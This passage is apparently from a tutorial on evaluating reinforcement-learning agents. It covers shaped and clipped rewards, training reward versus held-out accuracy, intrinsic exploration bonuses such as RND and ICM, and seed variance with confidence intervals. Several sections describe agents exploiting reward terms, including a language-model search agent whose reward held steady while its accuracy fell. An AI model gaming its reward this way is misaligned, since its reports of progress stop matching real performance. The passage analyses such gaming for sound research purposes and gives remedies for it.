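Even when potential-based shaping is implemented correctly, a plot of the shaped reward can rank agents in the wrong order, because the shaping terms cancel only if the rewards are summed with the same discount as F. In the maze with γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still at a distance of 10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. Without discounting, its rewards add up to 100 over 1,000 steps, while an agent that walks straight to the goal gets about 11.5. With the correct discounting, standing still returns about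 10.0 and walking to the goal returns about 10.9.

Clipping can reverse a ranking in a similar way. Suppose one Atari agent collects 30 rewards of 10 points and another collects five rewards of 200 points, so their game scores are 300 and 1,000. If the training code clips each reward to a maximum of 1, their training returns are 30 and 5. Clipping may still be useful, since it lets researchers use the same learning rate for games with very different scores. But the evaluation should use the original points, especially if only some methods clip their rewards.

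### Training reward and held-out accuracy

Language models often train on rewards that give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for models that answer questions by searching for information. The first rewards only answers that exactly match the reference. The second uses F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. The third also gives a wrong answer 0.1 if it has the correct format.

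The table shows the highest training reward and the highest exact-match rate during training, for one seed.

| Reward | Highest training reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 and format | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The reward with the highest training score had the lowest exact-match rate. The match rates differed by only 1.4 points, and one seed is not enough to establish which reward works best. But the training scores are not comparable. At the first measurement, all three models matched the reference in 4.5% to 4.8% of cases, while their training rewards already ranged from 0.045 to 0.113. The researchers therefore ranked the rewards by exact matches on separate questions.

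A training reward can also mislead within a single run. Verma describes a search agent whose reward held at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma's remedy is to give the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, so that the model cannot use them to make up for wrong answers.

This remedy limits one way of exploiting the reward, but a separate test is still necessary. Even a reward that depends only on correct answers may rise because the model has learned the training problems, while its accuracy on new problems stays the same or falls. If the training reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, Verma advises stopping the run and checking the reward.

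Training reward and held-out accuracy can favour different methods too. Verma compared four ways to stabilise the training of one type of large language model. The COMBO method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but when methods were ranked by their peak training reward over 100 steps, it came fourth and GSPO came first. COMBO had no validation scores after step 40, so the two rankings differ in training budget as well as measure, and the comparison can't show how much of the reversal came from using the training reward.

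### When a shaped return is a fair measure

Some terms that look like shaping are part of what the user wants. For example, a robot's energy use costs money however well the robot has learned. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per completed delivery and loses 0.05 per unit of energy. Robot A completes 95% of its deliveries and uses 4 units on each attempt, so its average return is 0.75. Robot B completes 97% and uses 9 units, so its average return is 0.52. If the penalty reflects the real price of energy, the combined return is the right measure, and choosing by success rate alone would select the wrong robot.

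One test of a reward term is whether it would still matter if the agent could learn well without it. Energy use would still matter, but a bonus for approaching the goal usually would not. Even when a penalty reflects something that matters, its weight may be a guess or vary between users. The paper should then also report the success rate and the penalized quantity separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

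If the shaping terms are there only to help the agent learn, the main result should be the task return or the success rate, which researchers can measure without using them for training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots on rewards that a model produces from video, then judges whether the robot succeeded using information from the simulator or the real environment that the agent never receives during training.

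A success rate also needs a clear definition. *SOLE-R1* counts an episode as successful if the robot meets the condition at any moment, so lifting an object counts even if the robot then drops it. A user who needs the object to stay in place should require success at the end of the episode. The two definitions could produce different rankings of a quick but clumsy robot and a slower, steadier one.

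The shaped return is still useful as a diagnostic. If it rises while the success rate stays at zero, the agent may be getting closer to the goal, or it may be exploiting the shaping terms. Plotting each term separately and watching a few episodes can help distinguish these cases. When no method completes the task within the budget, a direct measure of progress, such as the average final distance from the goal, can show which agents got closer. The paper should call this progress, not success, because the closest agent may have learned to hover near the goal without completing the task.

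## When the reported reward is an intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced, so two agents can receive different amounts for the same action in the same place, whereas a shaping term usually gives every agent the same amount for the same step. Intrinsic rewards can help a lot when the task reward is rare, but their average is a poor measure of how well a method works.

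### Three ways to compute a bonus

The simplest bonus counts visits:

r_int = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s during training, including the current visit. The first visit earns 1, the hundredth earns 0.1 and the ten-thousandth earns 0.01. Counting works only if states repeat, and camera images rarely do. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) therefore used a function called SimHash to group images and counted visits to each group.

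*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the results of its own actions. It makes these predictions in a learned feature space, using three networks:

- An encoder turns each observation s into a list of numbers, φ(s), called its features.
- An inverse model receives the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this task teaches the encoder to keep what the agent's actions affect and to drop the rest.
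- A forward model, f, predicts the next features from the current features and the action.

The bonus is the squared error of the forward model:

r_int = ‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed random network distillation (RND), which computes a bonus from two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs and does not involve predicting what happens next. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, so the bonus should be low in familiar places and high in new ones.

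### Why the averages do not compare

A count bonus lies between 0 and 1, but the other two have no natural scale. Multiplying the outputs of both RND networks by 10 would make every bonus 100 times as large, even if the agent had seen the same states. Burda and colleagues found that the scale varies greatly between environments and during training, so they divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's intrinsic returns. This makes it easier to choose a weight β that works in many environments, but the unit now depends on each agent's own history, so the averages of two agents still have different units.

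RND bonuses also differ between states before training starts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) treats this as a flaw, since these initial differences cannot reflect how often the agent has visited each state.

Even with the same count bonus, the average can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose both explore a maze of 100 squares for 1 million steps. Agent A finds every square early and visits each one about 10,000 times, so its bonus at the end is about 0.01 per step. Agent B stays in the same ten squares until 900 steps before the end, then discovers the other 90 and visits each of them ten times. Its average bonus over those 900 steps is about 0.50. B's latest bonuses are about 50 times higher than A's, although A had explored the whole maze long before and its bonus fell because it kept revisiting squares it had already found.

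The bonus also changes while the agent learns. Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal showed this in a small grid world (*Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*), where they trained an agent with PPO on the RND bonus alone. At several points, they measured how much the agent and a random policy each collected of the bonus as it was at that point.

| Episode | Trained agent | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
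| 10 | 218.77 | 41.01 |
| 15 | 14.71 | 27.34 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 21.50 |
| 25 | 1.36 | 12.03 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 10.64 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 5.95 |

The random policy's return fell by 85% even though the policy never changed. A learning curve of intrinsic reward therefore mixes changes in behaviour with changes in the reward itself. A researcher could remove the changes in the reward by scoring every agent with one frozen copy of the bonus. The scores would still depend on which agent's copy was used, because a frozen bonus measures what was new to the agent that trained it.

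### Whether novelty bonuses maximize novelty

From episode 15 on, the random policy in the table collects more of the bonus than the agent that trained on it. Mahankali and colleagues repeated the test with four settings for how strongly training encourages random actions, and the random policy collected more in 19 of the 24 comparisons. One likely reason is that the bonus shrinks wherever the agent goes, so by the time the agent has learned to reach a place with a high bonus, the bonus is higher elsewhere.

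RND was also an imperfect measure of novelty. A true count bonus can only fall, but the RND bonus in one corner of the grid rose from 0 at episode 10 to about 0.2 at episode 20. A larger predictor network did not fix this.

RND nevertheless helps on several Atari games, so the researchers tested whether novelty was the reason. They replaced RND's bonus with a potential-based shaping term whose potential was a random neural network, and re-randomized the network's last layer at regular intervals. This reward contains no information about novelty. They compared it with RND on 13 games where RND clearly beats plain PPO, with five runs per game. On a scale where PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1, the random reward scored 0.73, and it beat RND on seven games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known test of exploration, it scored only 0.22.

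Much of RND's benefit on these games may therefore come from disrupting the agent's usual behavior, and accurate novelty estimates may matter more where exploration is hardest. The evidence is only suggestive, because the scale magnifies noise on games where RND and PPO perform similarly. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the size of the novelty bonus as proof of how well an agent explores.

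### Attraction to noise

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck at anything unpredictable. The standard thought experiment is a television showing static. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps earning rewards and keeps watching. Its average intrinsic reward stays high even though it learns nothing.

ICM reduces the problem by ignoring whatever the agent's actions do not affect, such as static on a distant screen. But Hou, An and Du (2025) point out in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that the agent may have the remote control, so that its actions do affect the noise. RND avoids one source of error because its target always gives the same output for the same observation. Each new frame of static is still an observation the predictor has never seen, so the predictor's error may take a long time to fade.

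Hou and colleagues propose rewarding learning progress instead, which is the amount by which the latest update reduced the prediction error. Static earns almost no reward because the prediction error on it does not shrink. They tested several bonuses on a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, using five seeds. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. In a noisy version of the task, one extra action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers.

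| Bonus | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in ICM's feature space | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

ICM's bonus led to more exploration than learning progress in the noise-free version, but far less in the noisy one. Learning progress also beat disagreement in the noisy version, but by a small margin compared with the variation between runs. A ranking of bonuses from a noise-free simulator may therefore not hold in a place with screens, crowds or faulty sensors.

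### What an agent learns by maximizing its bonus

The agents in these experiments were imperfect, so a poor result might come from the learning algorithm rather than the bonus. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separate these two causes by asking what an agent would find out if it maximized its bonus perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Play doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that partly depend on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

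To compare two ways of acting, the researchers ask whether the record of one could stand in for the record of the other. An inspecting agent can imitate a playing agent's record: it copies down when the alarm rang and makes up the display's output from the known rule. The reverse is impossible. If a playing agent has heard nothing for 1,000 ticks, the alarm may never ring or may ring on the next tick, and the record looks the same either way. Any guess at the missing answer must then be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the worst-case error is

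(1 − s)/2

which is zero only if the agent always inspects. Inspection therefore gives strictly more information than play in this sense.

Several well-known bonuses still favour play:

- **Counts.** The display keeps producing different observations, so over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes a count-based bonus skips inspection.
- **Surprise.** A reward for improbable observations keeps paying for the display's randomness, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about it.
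- **Empowerment.** This objective rewards influence over future observations, and only an active display responds to the buttons.

The researchers found similar failures for three more objectives in small, separate environments. One is DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which gives the agent a random label in each episode and rewards it for visiting states from which a classifier can predict the label.

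Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. All four that were studied favour inspection when the agent discounts later rewards, but they differ in a second example, where the agent must find out four random bits (16 possibilities). One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three of them one by one and never the fourth.

| Reward for a change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one by one |
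|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared change in probabilities) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3.00 |

These totals are undiscounted. The absolute measure rewards movement, so three small steps score higher than one large step that reveals everything. A fourth measure, based on the Hellinger distance, fails in the same way. Information gain and the Brier reward favor the correct choice in both examples, provided the agent discounts in the alarm example. Without discounting, inspection and play have equal totals there over an unlimited time. Viteri and colleagues also prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive starting probability, the undiscounted totals of these two rewards always rise when exploration strictly improves.

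The alarm result describes the worst case, and the typical loss can be tiny. Under the paper's starting beliefs, the alarm has a one-half chance of never ringing, and each further tick of delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent alarm ticks, a playing agent would put the chance of a later ring at about 0.1%. The agent is still not certain, but it has learned nearly everything that matters for most decisions.

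The paper also studies only optimal policies, as its authors acknowledge. A real agent may never reach the optimum, and may pick up useful information along the way. The main comparison includes neither ICM nor RND. The results therefore show that a policy can score perfectly on some bonuses despite inferior exploration, but they do not predict which bonus will work best in training.

### Effects on behaviour and task return

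Kayal and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent has to find keys, doors and goals. The rewards were visit counts, ICM, DIAYN and a bonus for policy entropy, which encourages varied actions. Each agent trained for 40 million frames, with five seeds. The researchers recorded the task return, how many different observations and positions the agent reached, how random its policy was, and when it first found the reward.

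These measures ranked the methods differently. When agents received a compact description of the grid, counting led to the highest return in the fewest frames. DIAYN reached the most observations and positions in three of the four environments after its final stage of training, but usually had the lowest return. With images instead, counting did poorly in most environments, and the entropy bonus held up better. The researchers attribute this to SimHash losing important image details, whereas the entropy bonus does not depend on recognising states.

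Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) built on this study in *Minding Motivation* by looking more closely at what the trained agents do. They used tasks that PPO can mostly learn without a bonus, so that they had a normal policy for comparison. They ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on each of ten maps and compared the share of time it spent on each square with the share for an agent trained without a bonus. The sum of the absolute differences is the policy divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical shares to 2 for agents that never use the same squares.

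| Environment | Counts | Policy entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Empty | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

All three bonuses changed where the agents spent their time, but it is hard to tell by how much, because two agents trained without a bonus from different seeds would also differ, and the table doesn't report that difference. A large divergence is not necessarily bad. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open two doors in order, training without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while agents with the count bonus or ICM learned the task in all ten.

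In FourRooms, by contrast, all three bonuses lowered the average return, and the agents didn't cover more of the map. Heatmaps showed that agents with the entropy bonus or ICM searched rooms for longer than necessary, which the researchers interpret as distraction from the goal. They also tried a correction that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, but after short training, agents with the correction still behaved differently from the baseline.

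The study is harder to interpret because the paper gives three different training budgets, 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. Its listed settings, 1,000 rounds of 128 frames in each of 16 copies of the environment, come to 2.05 million. If the 2.05 million figure is right, the agents had about a twentieth of the training that Kayal and colleagues used. The shorter training might explain why only the count-based agents learned the largest DoorKey map, and why returns in FourRooms were about 0.6 instead of 0.9.

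Whether a bonus helps also depends on what the agent can already learn from the task reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a task in which the agent must discover an invisible path and remember it, since every wrong step sends it back. They kept the agent and the bonus fixed and changed only the task reward. The table gives success rates for RetNet, one of the memory networks they tested, after 20 million steps with ten seeds. E3B gives a bonus on every step for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode. NovelD gives a bonus only when the agent enters a state for the first time in an episode.

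| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the end | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Also a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Also 0.1 for each step of progress | 75% | 61% | 78% |

E3B raises the success rate by 40 points under the first reward and lowers it by 14 under the third. When the task reward itself indicates which squares to remember, a bonus on every step seems to hinder the agent. NovelD gives its bonus less often and does no clear harm. A paper that tests a bonus with only one version of the reward can't show whether the bonus helps in general.

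### Scores taken while the agent is still exploring

An intrinsic bonus can affect the score even when a paper reports only the task reward, because the agent has learned behaviour that seeks the bonus.

Suppose that an agent knows the 17-step route to the goal in a maze. With γ = 0.99, that route has a task return of 0.85. A side passage offers a loop of 60 squares, and the agent has visited each of them N times. With a count bonus and β = 0.1, taking the loop first earns a discounted bonus of about 4.53/√N. It also delays the goal to step 77, which lowers the task return to 0.47. The loop is worth its cost as long as

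4.53/√N > 0.39

which holds until N reaches about 138. If the budget runs out when N is 100, an agent that maximizes its training reward takes the loop and scores 0.47. With slightly more training, the same method scores 0.85. The first score says little about how well the agent knows the task, since it already knew the fast route.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in a small navigation task. The goal was at the top of the map, and coloured objects appeared at new random positions along a corridor at the bottom. The changing positions kept the RND bonus from vanishing, and agents with the bonus earned less task reward than agents without it.

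A low score at a fixed budget can therefore mean that an agent has not learned the task, or that it has learned the task but is still exploring. A separate test with the learned policy does not distinguish these cases, but plotting the weighted bonus beside the task return helps. If the bonus is still large compared with the task reward at the checkpoint, the score probably understates what the agent could do.

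### Decay, separate policies and constraints

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight of the bonus during training until the agent pursues only the task reward. The researcher has to choose how fast to reduce it, and the right speed depends on the task. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) found in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* that agents explored too little when the bonus faded quickly and that training suffered when it faded slowly. A score taken partway through such a schedule can understate what the method could do with a faster schedule, as with DQN's share of random actions.

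Schäfer and colleagues instead train two policies. The exploration policy acts in the environment and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. The exploitation policy learns from the same experience but only from the task reward, and researchers test this second policy. The experience comes from a different policy, so in one version the update multiplies each step's contribution by

ρ = π_exploit(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

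If the exploitation policy would take an action twice as often as the exploration policy did, that step counts double.

The experiments test the idea on two simple tasks. In DeepSea, the reward lies at the far corner of a grid, so exploring also helps the agent earn reward. In Hallway, the agent has to walk to a goal and then stay there, which conflicts with exploring further. The table compares an actor-critic method that uses a count bonus against the version with two policies. Each number is the average return over 100 tests during training, with five seeds, so it also reflects learning speed.

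| Task | One policy | Two policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, size 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, size 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal after 10 squares, 10 more beyond | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hallway, goal after 20 squares, 20 more beyond | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hallway, goal after 30 squares, 30 more beyond | −0.06 | 0.22 |

The second policy helped in the longer hallways and hurt in these two DeepSea tasks. Across both environments, the two-policy methods were less affected by badly chosen bonus weights, which may matter more than the averages when tuning takes a lot of compute. But a version based on DQN failed completely in Hallway. The suspected cause is that the two policies drift apart, so the exploitation policy has to learn from actions it would seldom take. Penalties that kept the policies close reduced the instability.

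Chen and colleagues turn the goal into a constraint. The agent should maximize the sum of both rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. That maximum is unknown, so the algorithm trains a task-only policy alongside the mixed one and compares them. The mixed policy learns from

(1 + α)·r_task + r_int

where r_int already includes its weight. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus regains influence.

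They compared this method, EIPO, with several alternatives on 61 Atari games with at least five seeds. They measured the probability that a run with the method beats a run of PPO without any bonus.

| Method | Probability of beating PPO without a bonus |
|---|---|
| RND with a fixed weight | 0.49 |
| The same, with normalized task rewards | 0.54 |
| Normalized, with a decaying bonus | 0.57 |
| Normalized, with two policies | 0.51 |
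| Normalized, with the constraint (EIPO) | 0.65 |

The 95% interval for EIPO runs from 0.62 to 0.67, so its advantage over PPO is clear. The interval for plain RND runs from 0.46 to 0.52, which fits an earlier study that compared bonuses on one shared Atari agent and found no consistent benefit. Adding decay to normalized RND gained only 0.03, so most of the combined gain over plain RND came from normalization. The two-policy entry is an adaptation that keeps the policies close together and may not show the original method at its best.

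The probability does not show how large the improvements are. On the games where RND beat plain PPO, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the intervals overlapped almost completely. The constraint therefore seems to help mainly by preventing the bonus from lowering scores on games where it isn't needed.

### Training without a task

Sometimes exploration is the aim of training, because nobody has chosen a task yet. Researchers can then measure how much of the environment the agent reached, or how quickly it later learns a task. Task return during training is not the right target in this case, and the average intrinsic reward is a poor substitute.

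Burda and colleagues used the first measure when they trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus alone. In one run, the agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The game score rose at first because the agent needed keys to enter new rooms. It did not stay high because, without a task reward, the agent had no reason to repeat what it had already done. The number of rooms found over the whole run is therefore a better measure than the score of the last checkpoint.

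Coverage needs a definition that noise cannot inflate. An agent watching static sees a different image on every frame, so it would get a high count of unique observations without exploring. Counting positions or rooms avoids this problem but can miss other things that matter, such as whether the agent picked up the key.

The second measure is the basis of *URLB* (Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark), by Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021). First, the agent trains for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, and the researchers save checkpoints at 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. They then train each checkpoint with a task reward for another 100,000 steps and measure its performance on the task. Comparing the four checkpoints shows whether longer pretraining makes later learning faster.

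The benchmark has 12 tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards with ten seeds. They kept the rest of the learning algorithm the same, because earlier papers had combined different intrinsic rewards with different algorithms. They divided each score by that of an agent trained on the task from the start for 2 million steps. None of the eight methods solved the benchmark.

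This procedure converts intrinsic rewards with unrelated scales into one comparable number, but an agent without pretraining might catch up if the second stage were much longer.

Pretraining also uses experience. One pretrained walker can serve all four walker tasks for a total of 2.4 million steps, whereas training a separate agent on each task for 2 million steps takes 8 million. If only one task follows, the pretrained agent uses 2.1 million steps, slightly more than the 2 million of ordinary training.

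Kayal and colleagues later trained DIAYN in two stages on MiniGrid and counted the pretraining toward the training budget. DIAYN spent 25 million of its 40 million frames without a task reward, while PPO trained on the task for all 40 million and achieved a higher return. This is the right comparison for someone who has only one task to solve.

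## Differences between training runs and how many runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same method can use the same reward, budget and rule for choosing a checkpoint, and still end with very different scores. If researchers make only a few runs of each method, the method with the better average may just have had luckier random seeds.

### Why early luck compounds

Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with the same method on a small maze, and the best and worst learning curves were far apart. Such differences begin with random starting weights and random events. They can grow because an agent produces its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on what the agent has already learned. An agent that happens to reach the goal early learns from that success, reaches the goal more often, and so gets more successes to learn from.

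Suppose an untrained agent has a 1% chance of reaching the goal in each episode, learns nothing until it first succeeds, and masters the task soon afterwards. About one run in ten will reach the goal within 10 episodes, and one in ten will need more than 229. With a budget of 200 episodes, about 13% of runs will end without having learned anything (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), compared with about 2% with a budget of 400. The runs split into those that learn the task and those that learn nothing, and the size of each group depends on the budget.

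A program that learns from a fixed set of examples does not have this feedback. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) repeated several standard supervised-learning experiments, such as training image classifiers, 100 times each. The middle 90% of the results never covered more than 5% of the possible range, while for reinforcement-learning agents it often covered several times as much.

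Fixing the seed does not solve the problem of differences between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that some GPU computations give slightly different results each time, so repeating a seed may not reproduce a run. More importantly, a result from one fixed set of seeds does not show whether the method would do as well with other seeds.

### Identical methods that appear to differ

Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like the results of two different algorithms. A statistical test, averaged over all of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability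 of a difference at least this large when there is no true difference. At the time, five or fewer runs were normal in deep reinforcement learning.

One split shows that this can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a few of them are bound to look extreme. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured the frequency. They took 42 runs of DDPG, another algorithm for simulated robots, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested each pair for a difference at the 5% level. One of their tests was Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different standard deviations:

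t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here x̄ is a group's mean score, s its standard deviation and n the number of runs in each group. With five runs per group, this test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and a second test, based on the bootstrap, did so about 10% of the time. False positives are therefore not unusual, although a difference as extreme as the one in the 2017 split would be. In one example, two groups of five identical DDPG agents differed with p = 0.031.

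The risk of finding a false difference grows with the number of comparisons. If two equally good methods are compared on ten tasks, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false difference is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, which would lower it to 0.5% here.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

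Tanaka and Mahmood ran a much larger study of how much results vary between runs. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs of each method on each task. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes, so the score reflects learning speed as well as final performance.

The scores often did not follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Some distributions had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks. A standard test found a significant departure from normality in about 68% of the cases. On pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pole upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero.

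The shape of the score distribution matters most when there are few runs. The mean of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed even if the scores are not, so formulas that assume a normal distribution work reasonably well for the mean of 100 runs. If the distribution has two peaks, one for failed runs and one for successful runs, the mean of three or five runs depends heavily on how many of them fail. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% with three runs, 17% with five and 3% with ten.

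To compare tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood divided the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores by the full range of possible scores. On 21 tasks, this measure averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC, an earlier version of TD-MPC2. They left out 27 other tasks because at least one method's 95th-percentile score was under 200 out of 1,000. A method that always fails has very consistent scores, so a small spread is a good sign only if the scores are also high.

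The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference between methods relative to the spread between runs, so a large spread does not make every comparison difficult. On five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow varied by similar amounts, 17% and 14% of the range. But Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 49% of the range and DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28%, so one of Rainbow's worst runs typically beat one of DQN's best. A handful of runs would be enough to rank the two.

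### Seed variance and evaluation noise

Some of the variation between scores is evaluation noise, the chance differences that appear when the same checkpoint is tested more than once. Reveron-Fonseca separated this noise from real differences between runs in the October 2026 comparison of agents with and without memory. The study trained each kind of agent with 30 seeds and tested every saved checkpoint three more times without changing its weights.

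The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the 64 test maps on average, and those without memory on 58.9%. The variance of a single run's score around such an average has three parts:

V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / M + σ²_noise / (M·R)

- σ²_seed measures real differences in skill between runs.
- σ²_seed×map appears because some runs do better on particular maps than others do.
- σ²_noise is the variance when the same agent plays the same map again.
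- M is the number of maps, and R is the number of times the agent plays each one.

For the agents without memory, the three estimates were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. With 64 maps and one evaluation, the second and third estimates are divided by 64, so V is 0.0032 + 0.0003 + 0.0021, or about 0.0055. Noise, the last term, accounts for 37% of V. For the agents with memory, noise accounted for 16%.

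More evaluations reduce only the last term. Testing each memory-free agent four times instead of once would lower V by about 28%, while training four times as many agents would lower the variance of the method's average by 75%. But testing is faster than training, which took 5 to 6 minutes per run in this study, compared with about one minute for the extra tests of all the run's checkpoints. Repeated testing is more valuable on small mathematics benchmarks for language models, where each question makes up a large share of the score.

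Evaluation noise had a much larger effect on the yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, because an agent close to the required success rate may pass one test and fail the next. When Reveron-Fonseca retested the same checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Noise accounted for an estimated 76% of the variance in the verdicts, although this estimate is very uncertain. Reducing a success rate to a yes-or-no verdict loses information, so the success rate is usually the better measure for comparing methods.

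If the claim is about new maps, the choice of maps adds uncertainty. Both kinds of agent played the same 64 maps, so an easy set would raise both scores. Estimating the gap between their scores to within 5 points on those maps takes 21 seeds. Estimating it that precisely for maps in general would take 178 seeds with the same 64 maps, so adding maps makes more sense.

### Spread and uncertainty about the mean

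A paper may report "410 ± 90" without stating what the 90 measures. It could be how much individual runs differ, which readers need to judge how reliably a method learns, or how uncertain the average is, which they need to judge whether one method is better on average.

In the earlier example, method A scores 500 in four runs and 50 in a fifth, for a mean of 410. The standard deviation of its scores, s, is 201. The standard error of the mean is

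s/√n = 201/√5 = 90

If a researcher made 500 runs and one in five still failed, the standard deviation would be 180, nearly the same as before, because the runs would vary just as much. The standard error would fall to 8, because the average would be known much more precisely. As Tanaka and Mahmood point out, a narrow standard-error band can therefore hide how often a method fails.

The standard deviation can also be misleading when the scores have two peaks. Suppose 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 900. The mean is 630 and the standard deviation is 412, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 218 to 1,042. That band leaves out the failed runs and includes scores that no run reached.

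A percentile range avoids this problem because it does not assume that the distribution has a particular shape. In the same example, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0 to 900. However, a percentile range needs many runs. With ten runs, there is a 60% chance that none comes from the worst 5% of the distribution (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), in which case the estimated range is likely to be too narrow.

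A tolerance interval allows for this because it is designed to contain a chosen share of all future runs with a chosen level of confidence, and it widens when there are fewer runs. If nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, a researcher needs 46 runs to claim with 95% confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest observed score covers at least 90% of all runs. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the simple percentile range because it is easier to interpret. That is reasonable with their 100 runs, but with five runs, plotting each score separately is probably more informative than either range.

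### The t interval

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the mean. The usual 95% interval is

x̄ ± t · s/√n

where t is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. It is large when n is small because s is then a poor estimate of the true standard deviation. The table gives the half-width of the interval, the distance from the mean to either end, when s is 5 points.

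| Runs | Multiplier t | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 4.303 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.093 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.984 | 1.0 |

Going from three runs to ten makes the interval 3.5 times narrower, and about half of that improvement comes from the smaller multiplier. Using a multiplier of 2 for three runs makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

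For method A, the interval is 410 ± 250, or 160 to 660, so five runs are not enough to establish that A's mean is above the baseline's 350. The upper end is also higher than any score A achieved, which suggests that the normal curve fits these scores badly.

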